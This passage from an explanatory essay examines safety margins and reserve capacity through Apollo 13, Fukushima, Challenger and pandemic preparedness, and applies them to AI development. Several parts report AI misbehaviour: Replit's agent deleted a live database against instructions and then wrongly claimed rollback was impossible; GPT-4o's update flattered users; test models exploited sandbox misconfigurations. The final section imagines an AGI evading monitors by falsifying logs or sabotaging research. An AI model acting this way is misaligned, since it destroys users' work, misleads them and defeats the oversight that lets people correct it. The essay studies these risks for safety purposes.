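An alarm protects people only if someone is allowed to investigate it and able to act on the result. The Seattle researchers had the swabs and a test but lacked permission to use them. Washington's state epidemiologist asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, to let the flu study test for the coronavirus. CDC officials referred the researchers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests. The FDA couldn't approve the work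 because the laboratory lacked a clinical certificate, which could take months to get.

Officials also objected that participants had not explicitly permitted this use of their swabs. The researchers eventually went ahead without approval. On 9 March, after their finding had become public, state regulators told them to stop testing, but GeekWire reported that the team had found a way to continue.

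The refusals probably cost less time than it might seem. Bedford and colleagues report that 5,270 swabs collected between 1 January and 20 February all tested negative. The first positive swab came from 21 February, and the team had its first positive result on 28 February. Permission in January would therefore have brought the discovery forward by a week at most. But a week mattered. At the researchers' estimated doubling time of 3.4 days, infections would have roughly quadrupled:

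growth in a week = 2^(7 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 4.2

Officials acted quickly on the result. KFF Health News' *How Intrepid Seattle Scientists Ramped Up Tests as Coronavirus Closed In* reports that local officials announced the spread the same evening, and that the FDA allowed private and academic laboratories to begin testing the next day. Public laboratories had been pressing the FDA for more freedom since 24 February, so the flu study may not have been the only cause of that change. But Bedford and colleagues link the finding to new testing criteria that covered people who hadn't travelled, and to the rapid introduction of social distancing.

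The rules had a purpose, since a false result from an uncertified laboratory can harm a patient. But officials could have decided before an emergency what a research project may do with an unexpected finding. They saw the value of existing flu surveillance. On 13 February, the health secretary announced a plan to use it for coronavirus testing in five cities, including Seattle (Michigan Public, 2020). Nearly four weeks later, the CDC's effort had still not gained momentum, according to The New York Times.

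OpenAI's testers were free to investigate GPT-4o but could not stop its release. After the episode, the company promised to consider blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. This will sometimes delay a harmless model, though not necessarily for long. A vague warning is a poor reason to abandon an update, but it can justify a few days of closer testing. A tester who suspects flattery, for example, can show the model a terrible business plan and see whether it praises the plan.

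ROME's developers could investigate the alarm because they had both the firewall alerts and the training logs. Security staff who can't see the training logs might reasonably conclude that a server was misconfigured, close the case and let the training continue.

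## Spare capacity for response and recovery

People who notice a failure and have the authority to act also need the resources to do so. Reserve capacity can meet dangers that a fixed defence can't, because people decide how to use it after they see what went wrong. A flood wall's height is chosen years in advance, but the owner of a portable pump can wait to see whether they need it to drain a cellar, feed a fire hose or refill a tank after a pipe breaks.

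The pump helps only under three conditions. It has to survive the event, so it shouldn't be stored in the cellar. The crew must be able to redirect it to the new job, which they can't do if the hose doesn't fit. And there must be enough time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to fetch and connect < time until the damage is permanent

Suppose water will ruin the cellar's electrical equipment after three hours. If the owner notices after an hour, spends half an hour deciding what to do and needs another hour to bring the pump, it arrives with half an hour to spare. If the water rises twice as fast, the pump arrives an hour too late.

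### Apollo 13's lifeboat

Apollo 13 left for the Moon in April 1970 with three astronauts and two joined spacecraft. The main one carried the crew and supplied their air and power. The other, the lunar module, was designed to land two of them on the Moon. Nearly 56 hours into the flight, a fire burst one of the main spacecraft's two oxygen tanks, and the damage made the other tank leak. The main spacecraft also used this oxygen to generate electricity, so the crew were about to lose both air and power.

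The lunar module had its own oxygen, batteries and engines, and the explosion left them intact. But its designers had meant it to support two people for two days, and it now had to support three people for four days, or 12 person-days instead of four.

In 1964, a planning group led by Grumman, the lander's builder, considered what the crew could do if the main spacecraft failed on the way to the Moon. Erickson (2020) reports that the group identified a "lifeboat" mission, which would need 10–15% more oxygen, water and power than a landing. The lander was still being designed, so Grumman could draw larger tanks and decide later whether to fill them. The engineer Cynthia Wells, who had worked on a lifeboat study years before the flight, recalled that "everybody laughed at it" (Oxford University Press, 2020).

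The lander's engine was a more conventional backup. Goodman (2009) explains in *Apollo 13 Guidance, Navigation, and Control Challenges* that the flight plan took the spacecraft off a path that would have brought it back to Earth without a major engine burn. Planners allowed this only if the lander's engine was available in case the main engine failed.

Preparation for the other jobs was patchier:

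| What the crew needed | Preparation before the flight |
|---|---|
| An engine to change course | Planned as a backup |
| Oxygen, water and power for longer | Larger tanks and a checklist for saving power |
| A quick start-up of the lander | Three checklists, none suited to this emergency |
| Carbon dioxide removal for three people | Too few canisters in the lander; the main spacecraft's didn't fit |
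| Power to recharge the batteries for landing on Earth | None |

*Day 3, part 3* (Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the lander's normal start-up took several hours and 59 pages of procedures. At one point, controllers estimated that the main spacecraft's last power source had 18 minutes left. The spacecraft's batteries could run for a while longer, but the crew needed them to get through the atmosphere. Controllers picked out the essential steps and got the lander working in less than an hour.

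The canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the air show how a reserve can survive and still be hard to redirect. The crew needed 85 hours of capacity and the lander had 53. The main spacecraft had another 182, but its canisters were square and the lander took round ones. Engineers on the ground designed an adapter from materials on board, and the crew built it. Carbon dioxide in the cabin then fell from the maximum that mission rules allowed to about a seventieth of that level.

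The crew also recharged the landing batteries from the lander, through a cable that normally carried power the other way. According to a document Erickson cites, this was not a design requirement and nobody had tried it before.

Accounts differ on how much of the emergency the controllers had practised. Thomas Kelly, Grumman's chief engineer on the lander, wrote that neither ground nor flight crews had rehearsed using it as a lifeboat. A newspaper reported during the flight that crews had simulated a loss of power in the main spacecraft many times. Both may be roughly right, because controllers had practised related emergencies but not this one. Erickson also writes that Grumman showed more foresight than NASA. Erickson's grandfather directed the lander programme at Grumman, so the claim deserves some caution, though the 1964 plan supports it.

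NASA's *Report of Apollo 13 Review Board* (1970) lists what remained when the crew released the lander: about 4½ hours of power, 5½ hours of water and 124 hours of oxygen. The supplies lasted mainly because the crew switched equipment off, which cut the lander's use of electricity to about a fifth of normal, and less because of the extra tank capacity. Towards the end, controllers let the crew use more than planned, which partly explains why some remainders were small.

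Timing mattered more. If the tank had burst after the Moon landing, the crew would already have left the lander's lower half, with its main batteries, on the surface. The accident also happened while lander specialists were on duty for a scheduled inspection. If it had happened at another point on the way out, Mission Control would have needed at least half an hour to assemble a full team.

The lifeboat was therefore partly planned. Engineers had anticipated losing the main spacecraft, though not from this cause, and the crew and controllers improvised much of the rest. NASA's review board accepted that nobody can rehearse every contingency. It recommended checking whether supplies and emergency equipment in both spacecraft could be made more useful in a lifeboat, which would have helped with the canisters.

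### What survived at Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had backup generators in case of power cuts, but it lost most of them in the same disaster that made them necessary. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused the plant's three running reactors to shut down. Reactors keep producing heat after a shutdown and need cooling for days. A tsunami more than 14 metres high then flooded the site and most of the generators, many of which were in basements. The fuel in all three reactors melted. One generator, cooled by air instead of seawater and housed in a separate building, kept running and helped save two other reactors.

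The plant's emergency building fared much better. In 2007, an earthquake struck another plant owned by the same company, TEPCO, and staff could not enter many of its buildings. TEPCO then built buildings protected against shaking, each with an emergency response centre, communications and power supplies. The one at Fukushima Daiichi opened in July 2010, eight months before the tsunami.

Staff ran the response from this building. Kyodo's *IAEA official pushes Japan to install quake-resistant response centers for nuclear emergencies* reports that Juan Carlos Lentijo, a senior official at the UN's nuclear agency, called it instrumental in the effort to limit the accident. TEPCO had built it because of an earthquake, but people managing a crisis need shelter, telephones and electricity whether they face an earthquake, a flood or a meltdown. The building helped staff respond, but it couldn't cool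 the reactors, so they still needed other equipment.

TEPCO had also put fire engines at its plants after the 2007 earthquake, and workers at Fukushima used them to pump water into the reactors. But debris, damaged roads and difficulty getting water in delayed the pumping until it was too late to prevent the meltdowns. The fire engines met the condition of being redirectable, since they could do a job quite different from fighting fires, but the workers didn't have enough time.

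### Portable pumps for American reactors

American nuclear plants already had some portable equipment because of a different threat. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to prepare for losing a large area to explosions or fire. They acquired portable pumps and planned how to keep the fuel cool if much of the fixed equipment was gone.

This equipment could also help after a flood. However, plants had not been required to protect it against earthquakes and floods, and it might serve only one reactor at a time. That might be enough after an attack, but a tsunami can disable every reactor on a site. The commission's task force on Fukushima therefore recommended better protection and enough equipment for several reactors.

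In March 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered nuclear plants to be able to cope indefinitely without their installed sources of alternating current. A commission document describes three phases. Staff first use whatever installed equipment still works, such as batteries, then connect portable equipment kept on the site, and finally use supplies from elsewhere. The plan must work even if all the site's reactors are in trouble at once.

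Each phase gives staff time to start the next. Suppose a plant's batteries last eight hours and its staff need six to connect a portable generator, which leaves two hours to spare. If the generator has fuel for three days and outside help takes one day to arrive, the plant has another two days to spare. A blocked road that delays help by a day would still leave one of those days. But if a blocked path on the site delays the generator by three hours, the plant loses power because the batteries run out before staff can connect it.

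The nuclear industry presented its purchases, which included pumps, generators, cables, satellite phones, food and water, as protection against extreme events "no matter what the cause", according to Power Magazine. One estimate of the cost was up to $2 million per reactor, and the first order was for 300 items. Planners also had to decide where to keep shared equipment. An industry official warned that a site with good transport links might be exposed to tornadoes or earthquakes, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The industry put its two national depots in Memphis and Phoenix, far enough apart that one disaster is unlikely to disable both.

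The rules for equipment at the plants are less demanding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) made the 2012 requirements permanent. A draft would also have required plants to account for new estimates of the floods and earthquakes they might face. The final rule dropped this and requires reasonable protection only against natural events as large as those assumed in the plant's original design.

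Suppose a plant was designed for a five-metre flood, but a new estimate puts the worst flood at seven metres. The rule requires the plant to protect its portable pumps only against the flood it was designed for, so storing them at six metres is enough to comply. A seven-metre flood could then disable both the fixed and portable pumps. The commission argued that adequate safety did not require more protection at every plant, and that it could deal with individual plants through a separate review. That review may close the gap where it is largest. Still, it is strange that a rule for disasters larger than the design assumed does not require the equipment to be protected against them.

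### COVID-19 as a test of general preparedness

COVID-19 allowed a statistical test of countries' general preparedness. In October 2019, a few weeks before the first known cases, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks of any disease. The average score was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and later had one of the highest death tolls in the world.

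Early studies suggested that this problem extended beyond the United States. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020, *Epidemiology & Infection*) compared scores with reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to report somewhat more deaths (correlation +0.31). In a model that accounted for age, the score had no clear effect, but each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths. On that estimate, a country where 20% of people are 65 or over would have about four times the death rate of one where 5% are (1.10¹⁵ ≈ 4.2).

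Age matters because rich countries tend to have both high scores and old populations. Rich countries also count deaths better. Good laboratories raise a country's score in the index, and they also help it identify COVID-19 deaths that another country would miss. Reported deaths therefore depend on both how bad the epidemic was and how well the country recorded deaths.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, tried to correct for both problems. They used estimates of excess deaths, the number above what would be normal for the period, whether or not a doctor had diagnosed COVID-19. They then calculated

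comparative mortality ratio = estimated excess deaths ÷ deaths expected from the country's age structure

The expected number comes from applying one reference country's death rates at each age to everyone else. Two imaginary countries show how much this can change the comparison:

| Deaths per million | Older country, high score | Younger country, low score |
|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 2,700 | 300 |
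| Estimated excess deaths | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Deaths expected from age structure | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The older country reports nine times as many deaths, but its ratio is half as high.

After these corrections and an adjustment for national income, higher scores were associated with lower mortality (coefficient −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08). The early finding is therefore weak evidence against preparedness, because differences in age and record-keeping could explain much of it.

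The case in favour is still modest. Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, but the result did not hold with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Many countries lack complete death records, so researchers fill the gaps with models, and the choice of model evidently affects the result. Several members of Ledesma's team also worked for the organisation that publishes the index.

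Another large study that adjusted for age reached a different conclusion. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) examined 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. These results don't directly refute the other study, because this one analyzed infections and deaths among the infected separately and adjusted for different national characteristics. But a benefit that appears with some reasonable methods and disappears with others is probably either not very large or poorly measured by the index.

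One reason may be that the index mostly measures what a country has, not whether its leaders will use it. A laboratory that can test for any virus contributes little if officials won't allow the tests, as the Seattle Flu Study found. Trust may matter for a similar reason, since government advice to stay home has little effect if people ignore it.

### Planning for all hazards or for named ones

In all-hazards planning, emergency planners prepare for tasks that most disasters require, such as communication, command and moving patients. They can instead plan for specific dangers, for instance by stockpiling an influenza drug. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in 2024, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, one caused by influenza. Influenza drugs did not work against the coronavirus, but spare hospital beds would have helped.

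A simple calculation shows when each kind of plan is better. Suppose a named plan would prevent 80% of the harm from an influenza pandemic but none from other disasters. For the same money, a general plan would prevent 30% of the harm from any disaster. If influenza accounts for a share *p* of all expected harm, the named plan is better when

0.8 × p > 0.3, or p > 37.5%

A government that expects influenza to cause half the harm should fund the named plan first. If it thinks influenza's true share could be 20% because its list of dangers is incomplete, the general plan is better. The pandemic studies are relevant to the 30% in this example, and they suggest planners should not assume a large figure without evidence.

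Planners can usually combine defences against specific risks with spare capacity. A mixture will often prevent more harm than either alone, because the first few spare beds or pumps usually help more than the hundredth. American reactors, for example, have fixed defences against floods up to a stated height and portable pumps for when those defences fail.

### Restoring data and models

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin had spent several days building with it. Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, and an ordinary rollback recovered it.

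When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback could not restore the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and reported that it worked. The backup had survived and there was time to use it, but wrong information from the system that had failed nearly stopped him from trying. It is safer to check a backup directly and to practise restoring it before anything goes wrong.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That separation makes a repeat less likely. Backups also help if the next deletion has a different cause, as long as the agent can't delete them too. An agent with permission to manage storage might remove the database and every copy in the same minute.

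Backups also have to go back far enough. Suppose a company backs up its data every night and keeps each backup for 30 days. If an agent deletes everything, the company loses at most a day's work. If the agent instead introduces small errors into customer records and nobody notices for 40 days, every remaining backup contains errors. Keeping one backup a month for a year would solve this at little cost, though the company would have to work out which later changes were genuine.

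Developers can roll back a model in much the same way, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. This removes a fault that arrived with an update, even if nobody can explain it, but not a fault that all the stored versions share. An older model may lack abilities that customers depend on, so a developer that has never practised a withdrawal may hesitate when it needs one.

### Incident teams and methods held in reserve

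Staff are perhaps the most flexible reserve, because they can work out a response to something that isn't in any plan. An AI developer's incident team needs people on call, access to logs and permission to shut a system down. It also needs tools that don't depend on the system under investigation. If engineers use the model they are investigating to read logs, write fixes and control access to servers, shutting it down could also disable the response. Keeping an older model and some manual procedures ready would reduce the risk of this common-cause failure.

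Developers could also keep alignment methods in reserve, as Dung and Mai propose, in case the ones in use fail. The same three conditions apply. A spare method must not share the weakness that made the others fail. It must work on the developer's existing model, which may rule out a method that requires building a different kind of system from scratch. And the developer must have time to apply it. A delay like Anthropic's six weeks helps only with the last condition.

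A method that hasn't been tried before an emergency is also hard to trust. Grumman could enlarge the lunar module's tanks in 1964 because the extra capacity was simple and the designers knew how to use water and oxygen. By contrast, nobody can be sure that an alignment method tested on small models will work on a much more capable one. Developers could test it regularly on copies of their current models without releasing the results as products. This would take computing power and researchers' time, but it would reveal any mismatch between the method and the models before developers needed to rely on it.

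### Harms that rollback can't undo

Some AI harms become permanent before any reserve could help. The release of a model's weights is a clear example. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

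A developer that deliberately publishes a model's weights also gives up the ability to withdraw the model. If researchers later discover that it has a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it and train away its refusals. Publication still has benefits, including letting outsiders study the model and go on using it if the company closes.

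Other harms to people cannot be undone even when the system is easy to restore. OpenAI could bring back the earlier GPT-4o, but it could not undo an impulsive decision that a user had made with encouragement from the flattering version. If a model helps someone publish instructions for a weapon, deleting the model does not remove the instructions.

The useful reserves in these cases are mostly outside the AI company. Software firms can repair the flaws that a leaked model finds, banks can freeze stolen money, and hospitals can treat the injured. They can do more if they learn of the danger early, so a developer that discovers it first can help by warning them before it has a full explanation.

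## How margins are used up, misread or turned into new weaknesses

A margin that nobody has needed for years can look like waste. People may then use it to save money or work faster, and have less left when something unexpected happens.

### Drift toward an accident

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) explained how an organisation can lose its safety margin without anyone deciding to take a large risk. Managers try small changes to cut costs, staff try them to save effort, and both keep the ones that help. Since precautions take time and money, many of these changes bring the work a little closer to an accident.

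Backups can hide this drift. Suppose workers at a chemical plant make ten dangerous mistakes a year, and three independent checks each miss 10% of them:

three checks: 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01 accidents a year, or one a century

two checks: 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 accidents a year, or one a decade

one check: 10 × 0.1 = 1 accident a year

If one of three teams that each do a safety check at a plant is hurried and stops doing its check, the plant will probably still run for several years without an accident. Another team may then drop its own check because it thinks the other two teams are still doing theirs. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to decay in this way wherever pressure to cut costs dominates.

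One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. His chart of the decisions behind the accident includes extra equipment that made the ship heavier, overloaded lorries, too many passengers, a transfer to a different port and pressure to leave on time. People in different departments made these decisions, and none of them could see the whole situation. Rasmussen thought that if someone had prevented the final mistake in such a case, another mistake would very likely have caused an accident later.

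This account of drift is hard to prove because investigators study the companies that had accidents, while many others cut costs just as hard and never came before a court. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that the account is coherent, but not how common drift is.

Rasmussen expected people to use up wider margins too. He preferred to let people practise working near the danger and to show them where it begins, as a light on a ferry's bridge does when it shows whether the bow doors are shut. This is sensible for a known danger, but nobody can install a warning light for a danger they haven't thought of. Protection against unanticipated risks therefore depends more on margins that are hard to use up, such as steel already inside a column.

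### Better brakes and faster driving

Individuals may also use up a margin. Hansson notes that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. Some psychologists explain this with risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep their perceived risk roughly constant.

The distance a car needs to stop, once the driver brakes, is

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

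A car that can brake 25% harder can go about 12% faster and still stop in the same distance, because √1.25 ≈ 1.12. If the car in front stops suddenly, the driver behind is as well protected as before. But the faster car carries 25% more energy into any collision that the brakes don't prevent, such as one with a deer that jumps out at the last moment. A driver who uses up a margin against one danger can therefore be more exposed to others.

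*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment in Munich in the 1980s that randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. The two groups had similar overall accident rates but different kinds of accident. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers offset the brakes' benefit, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

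American studies conflict on whether drivers offset the benefits of safety features. Purdue News reports that an analysis of five years of Washington State data concluded that changes in driving had cancelled out the modest benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes. But Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, found no significant difference in speed on real roads between cars with and without anti-lock brakes. They measured speeds with a laser gun from bridges over four Ohio highways, recorded nearly 10,000 number plates on video, and worked out which cars had anti-lock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster at every site, but the differences could easily have been chance.

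Mazzae and colleagues conclude that drivers do not adapt to anti-lock brakes in everyday driving. That goes somewhat further than their data, because they measured only speed, and drivers could also compensate by following too closely or paying less attention. A plausible reason they give why drivers might not adapt is that many know little about the brakes. In an earlier closed-course experiment, drivers went faster if they had been told about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and had practised braking hard. But in a national survey, many people did not know what the brakes did, and 18% did not know whether their own car had them.

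The same research programme found that anti-lock brakes shortened stopping distances on most surfaces but lengthened them by 27% on loose gravel, where compensating by driving faster would be especially dangerous. A driver who had sped up by 12% because of the new brakes would need about 59% more distance to stop on gravel than before (1.12² × 1.27 ≈ 1.59).

### Evidence of drift in AI development

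AI developers know which safeguards they have, so they can compensate for them more deliberately than drivers do. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public with strict filters and to vetted users with fewer. If the filters are what make the public release acceptable, Anthropic is using them to release a more capable model, as a driver uses better brakes to go faster. This may be a good trade for the dangers the filters cover, but it gives the public a more capable model with no added protection against other dangers.

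The evidence of gradual drift is weaker. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024 and later narrowed its commitment to pause, both during intense competition between developers. These changes fit Rasmussen's account, but Anthropic said it dropped the buffer because it could not measure it well enough. Companies have also made more cautious choices. Anthropic delayed training its next model, and OpenAI accepted extra computing costs for monitoring.

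The test machines that Anthropic and an outside company left connected to the internet resemble the Zeebrugge case more closely, because neither company correctly understood the whole arrangement. But there is no evidence that pressure to save money caused the misunderstanding. To tell drift from ordinary error, outsiders would need to know how often a company's staff skip or waive a safety check, whether the rate is rising, and what reasons they give.

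### NASA's safety factor of three

People can also believe they have a margin when they don't. The space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters had rubber seals in their joints. Hot gas had eroded these seals on some flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the seal's radius. NASA knew from an experiment that a seal failed only when it was cut one full radius deep. When officials considered whether it was safe to launch *Challenger* in January 1986, they described this as "a safety factor of three".

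In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman called this a strange use of the term "safety factor". He compared the seal with a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load without damage. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers had not meant the seals to erode, so any erosion was a sign that they had misunderstood something.

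NASA also had a formula for predicting the erosion, fitted to data on a similar material. Some of the data points were twice as high as the curve, so if the formula predicted erosion of a third of the radius, two-thirds would have been unsurprising, even without errors in the rest of the model. The strength of the gas jet depended on holes in the joint's putty, which nobody could predict. Gas had also leaked past seals on some flights, which suggested that a seal could fail before it eroded all the way through.

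Officials also took comfort from the shuttle programme's first 24 flights, which had all returned before *Challenger* was lost on the 25th. But even if each flight had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be 62% (0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62). NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100.

Feynman found that NASA had also weakened a safety factor for the main engines, which worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight. The original rule seems to have required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as NASA wanted to certify. NASA later applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines. In one pump, inspectors found cracked turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Halving that time would have given a limit of about 690 seconds, but NASA set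 the limit at 1,375.

NASA defended the new limit of 1,375 seconds by pointing to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. The limit looked cautious because it was less than half that time. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, and some later tests produced cracks after only 1,150 seconds. NASA then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke completely. Feynman accepted that this might be safe if engineers inspected the blades between flights, but asked how NASA knew that a crack could never grow into a break during a single flight.

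It is reasonable to rely on what remains of a margin only when the damage is well understood. Roebling also found a defect in the Brooklyn Bridge and announced that a safety factor of five remained, but he understood how bad wire weakens a cable, could estimate how much of it there was, and had stopped more from going in. NASA did not know why the erosion varied from flight to flight.

The same caution applies to AI sandboxes. Anthropic found that models in its test environments had exploited configuration mistakes without compromising any outside system. If engineers know exactly which barrier stopped the models and why, they can trust it to some extent. Otherwise they should treat these runs as warnings, as NASA should have treated the eroded seals.

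### Dangers that get no share of the budget

Good planning can also leave a system exposed to unanticipated risks. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle introduced a model of this in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (2000). A designer divides a fixed budget among a list of dangers. In the simplest version, the expected loss from a danger is *p/r*, where *p* is its assumed probability and *r* is the share of the budget spent on it, so doubling the spending on a danger halves the expected loss.

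The designer wants to minimise

total loss = p₁/r₁ + p₂/r₂ + …

while the shares add up to 1. At the best split, moving a little money from one danger to another brings no improvement. An extra pound spent on a danger reduces its loss in proportion to p/r², so this quantity must be the same for every danger. That makes *r* proportional to the square root of *p*:

| Danger | Assumed probability | Square root | Share of budget |
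|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.8 ÷ 1.4 = 57% |
| Flood | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.6 ÷ 1.4 = 43% |
| Not on the list | 0 | 0 | 0% |

This plan's total loss is 0.64 ÷ 0.57 + 0.36 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 1.96. Splitting the budget equally among the three dangers would give a loss of 3.00, so this plan cuts the loss from fire and flood by about a third. But it spends nothing on the unlisted danger. If that danger is possible after all, the formula gives an infinite loss, which in reality might mean that the danger destroys everything it can reach.

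Taking the square root gives rare dangers a larger share of the budget than their probabilities alone would. If the designer gives the missing danger a probability of 0.01, its share becomes 0.1 ÷ 1.5, or about 7%, and the expected loss from fire and flood rises only from 1.96 to 2.10. The plan neglects the missing danger because the designer gave it a probability of zero, a much bigger mistake than underestimating it.

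It is harder to say what the 7% should buy, since a designer can't order equipment for a danger nobody has named. In the model in Manning, Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, dangers interact only by competing for the same budget, so money spent on fire does nothing against flood. The model assumes there is no incidental protection, such as a portable pump that helps against both, so it can't show that such protection is rare.

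Carlson and Doyle also imagined a forester who plants trees and leaves gaps as firebreaks. A spark burns every tree up to the nearest gap. To harvest as much as possible, the forester puts many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. This forest survives the usual sparks very well, but if the pattern of sparks changes, a single spark can burn a huge area. Manning and colleagues call such systems "robust, yet fragile".

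Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, showed that a forester who gives extra weight to large losses can avoid the largest fires while giving up little of the harvest. This forester makes the biggest patches smaller, which is a form of containment. In their simulated forest, this reduced the average harvest from 90.4% of the area to 90.0%, or to 88.8% with a stronger dislike of large losses. They expected the smaller patches to help if the pattern of sparks changed or a firebreak had a gap, but they did not test this. They also warn that caution could reduce the average yield more in other models.

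Real systems may not have become fragile in this way. Manning and colleagues report that the model matches the sizes of wildfires and power cuts, but Newman and colleagues derived a different pattern from a closely related version, one that did not match real forest fires. Other mechanisms can also produce similar patterns. The calculation is still useful as a warning to anyone who divides a safety budget according to a list of anticipated risks.

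### When suppressing one disturbance amplifies another

Some safeguards make other dangers worse. For example, strong connections between the parts of a building can let a falling corner drag down the rest. In control theory, the mathematics of self-correcting systems, a theorem shows that such a trade-off is unavoidable under certain conditions.

Many noise-cancelling headphones, for example, use a microphone inside the ear cup to pick up noise, then play a sound that opposes it. Engineers describe the result with the sensitivity, |S|, which is the noise with the correction on divided by the noise with it off. A sensitivity of 0.5 at some frequency means the headphones halve the noise there, and a sensitivity of 2 means they double it.

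The engineer Hendrik Bode worked out in the 1940s how the sensitivities at different frequencies are related. In the most common case,

∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0, over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative where the system reduces a disturbance and positive where it amplifies one, so reduction and amplification must balance. If the headphones halve the noise over a range 10 units wide, that contributes 10 × ln 0.5 ≈ −6.9. Amplification elsewhere must then contribute +6.9, for instance by doubling the noise over another 10 units or increasing it by 7% over 100 units. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) quotes the engineer Gunter Stein's name for it, "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

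Chen's *Principles of feedback design* sets out the conditions for this trade-off. The system must correct itself by feedback, be described by linear equations of a standard kind, and be stable both with and without the correction. Its response must also fade faster than 1/ω at high frequencies, as it does in most mechanical systems. If the response fades only in proportion to 1/ω, the total can be negative, and the system may reduce some disturbances without amplifying any. If the system is unstable without the correction, the trade-off gets worse. Stein's 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable* is about these limits.

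If a system meets the theorem's conditions, the theorem gives engineers good reason to test it against disturbances outside the range they designed for. A designer who looks only at the range where the correction reduces disturbances may think it has no drawbacks.

The theorem applies to feedback systems, so it does not show that every safeguard moves danger somewhere else. Thicker columns and filters that block questions about weapons are not feedback systems. OpenAI's training on good traits improved its model on most of the independent tests, which a conservation law of this kind would not predict. AI training can have harmful side effects, but researchers have to look for them in each case.

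### A load that looks for weak points

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, thinks the comparison with engineering has a deeper problem. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he argues that engineers can choose a sensible margin only because they already know exactly what the device should do, what conditions it will meet, and how it works in enough detail to predict test results. They also compare many measurements with those predictions, and a mismatch can reveal a problem nobody had thought of.

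Byrnes writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the work of a top human expert in almost any field. His example is an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a cloud computing business, because none existed. The AI would be valuable because it could do things its owners had not imagined, so nobody could specify in advance what it should do.

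Byrnes still thinks developers need engineering. Some of his former colleagues built an instrument for a spacecraft that flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere, and it had to work the first time. He thinks AGI will also have to work the first time it gets a real opportunity to seize power, so developers need the kind of understanding his colleagues had, and he thinks they are nowhere near it.

There is also a difference between a storm and an opponent. Imagine a warehouse with 100 doors, of which 99 are strong and one is weak. If a storm throws a branch at one door at random, there is a 1% chance that it hits the weak one. A burglar who can try every door will get in. Doubling the strength of the 99 good doors nearly doubles the average strength and makes no difference to the burglar:

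random load: chance of failure = average over all the doors

searching opponent: chance of failure = chance at the weakest door

AI safeguards already face human attackers. One of the image classifiers described earlier did much worse when the attacker could pick the most effective of several attacks. A capable AI system with harmful aims could also search for the most effective attack, and, unlike traffic on a bridge, it might interfere with the people and programs monitoring it. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, gives examples such as falsifying logs, sabotaging research and influencing lawmakers.

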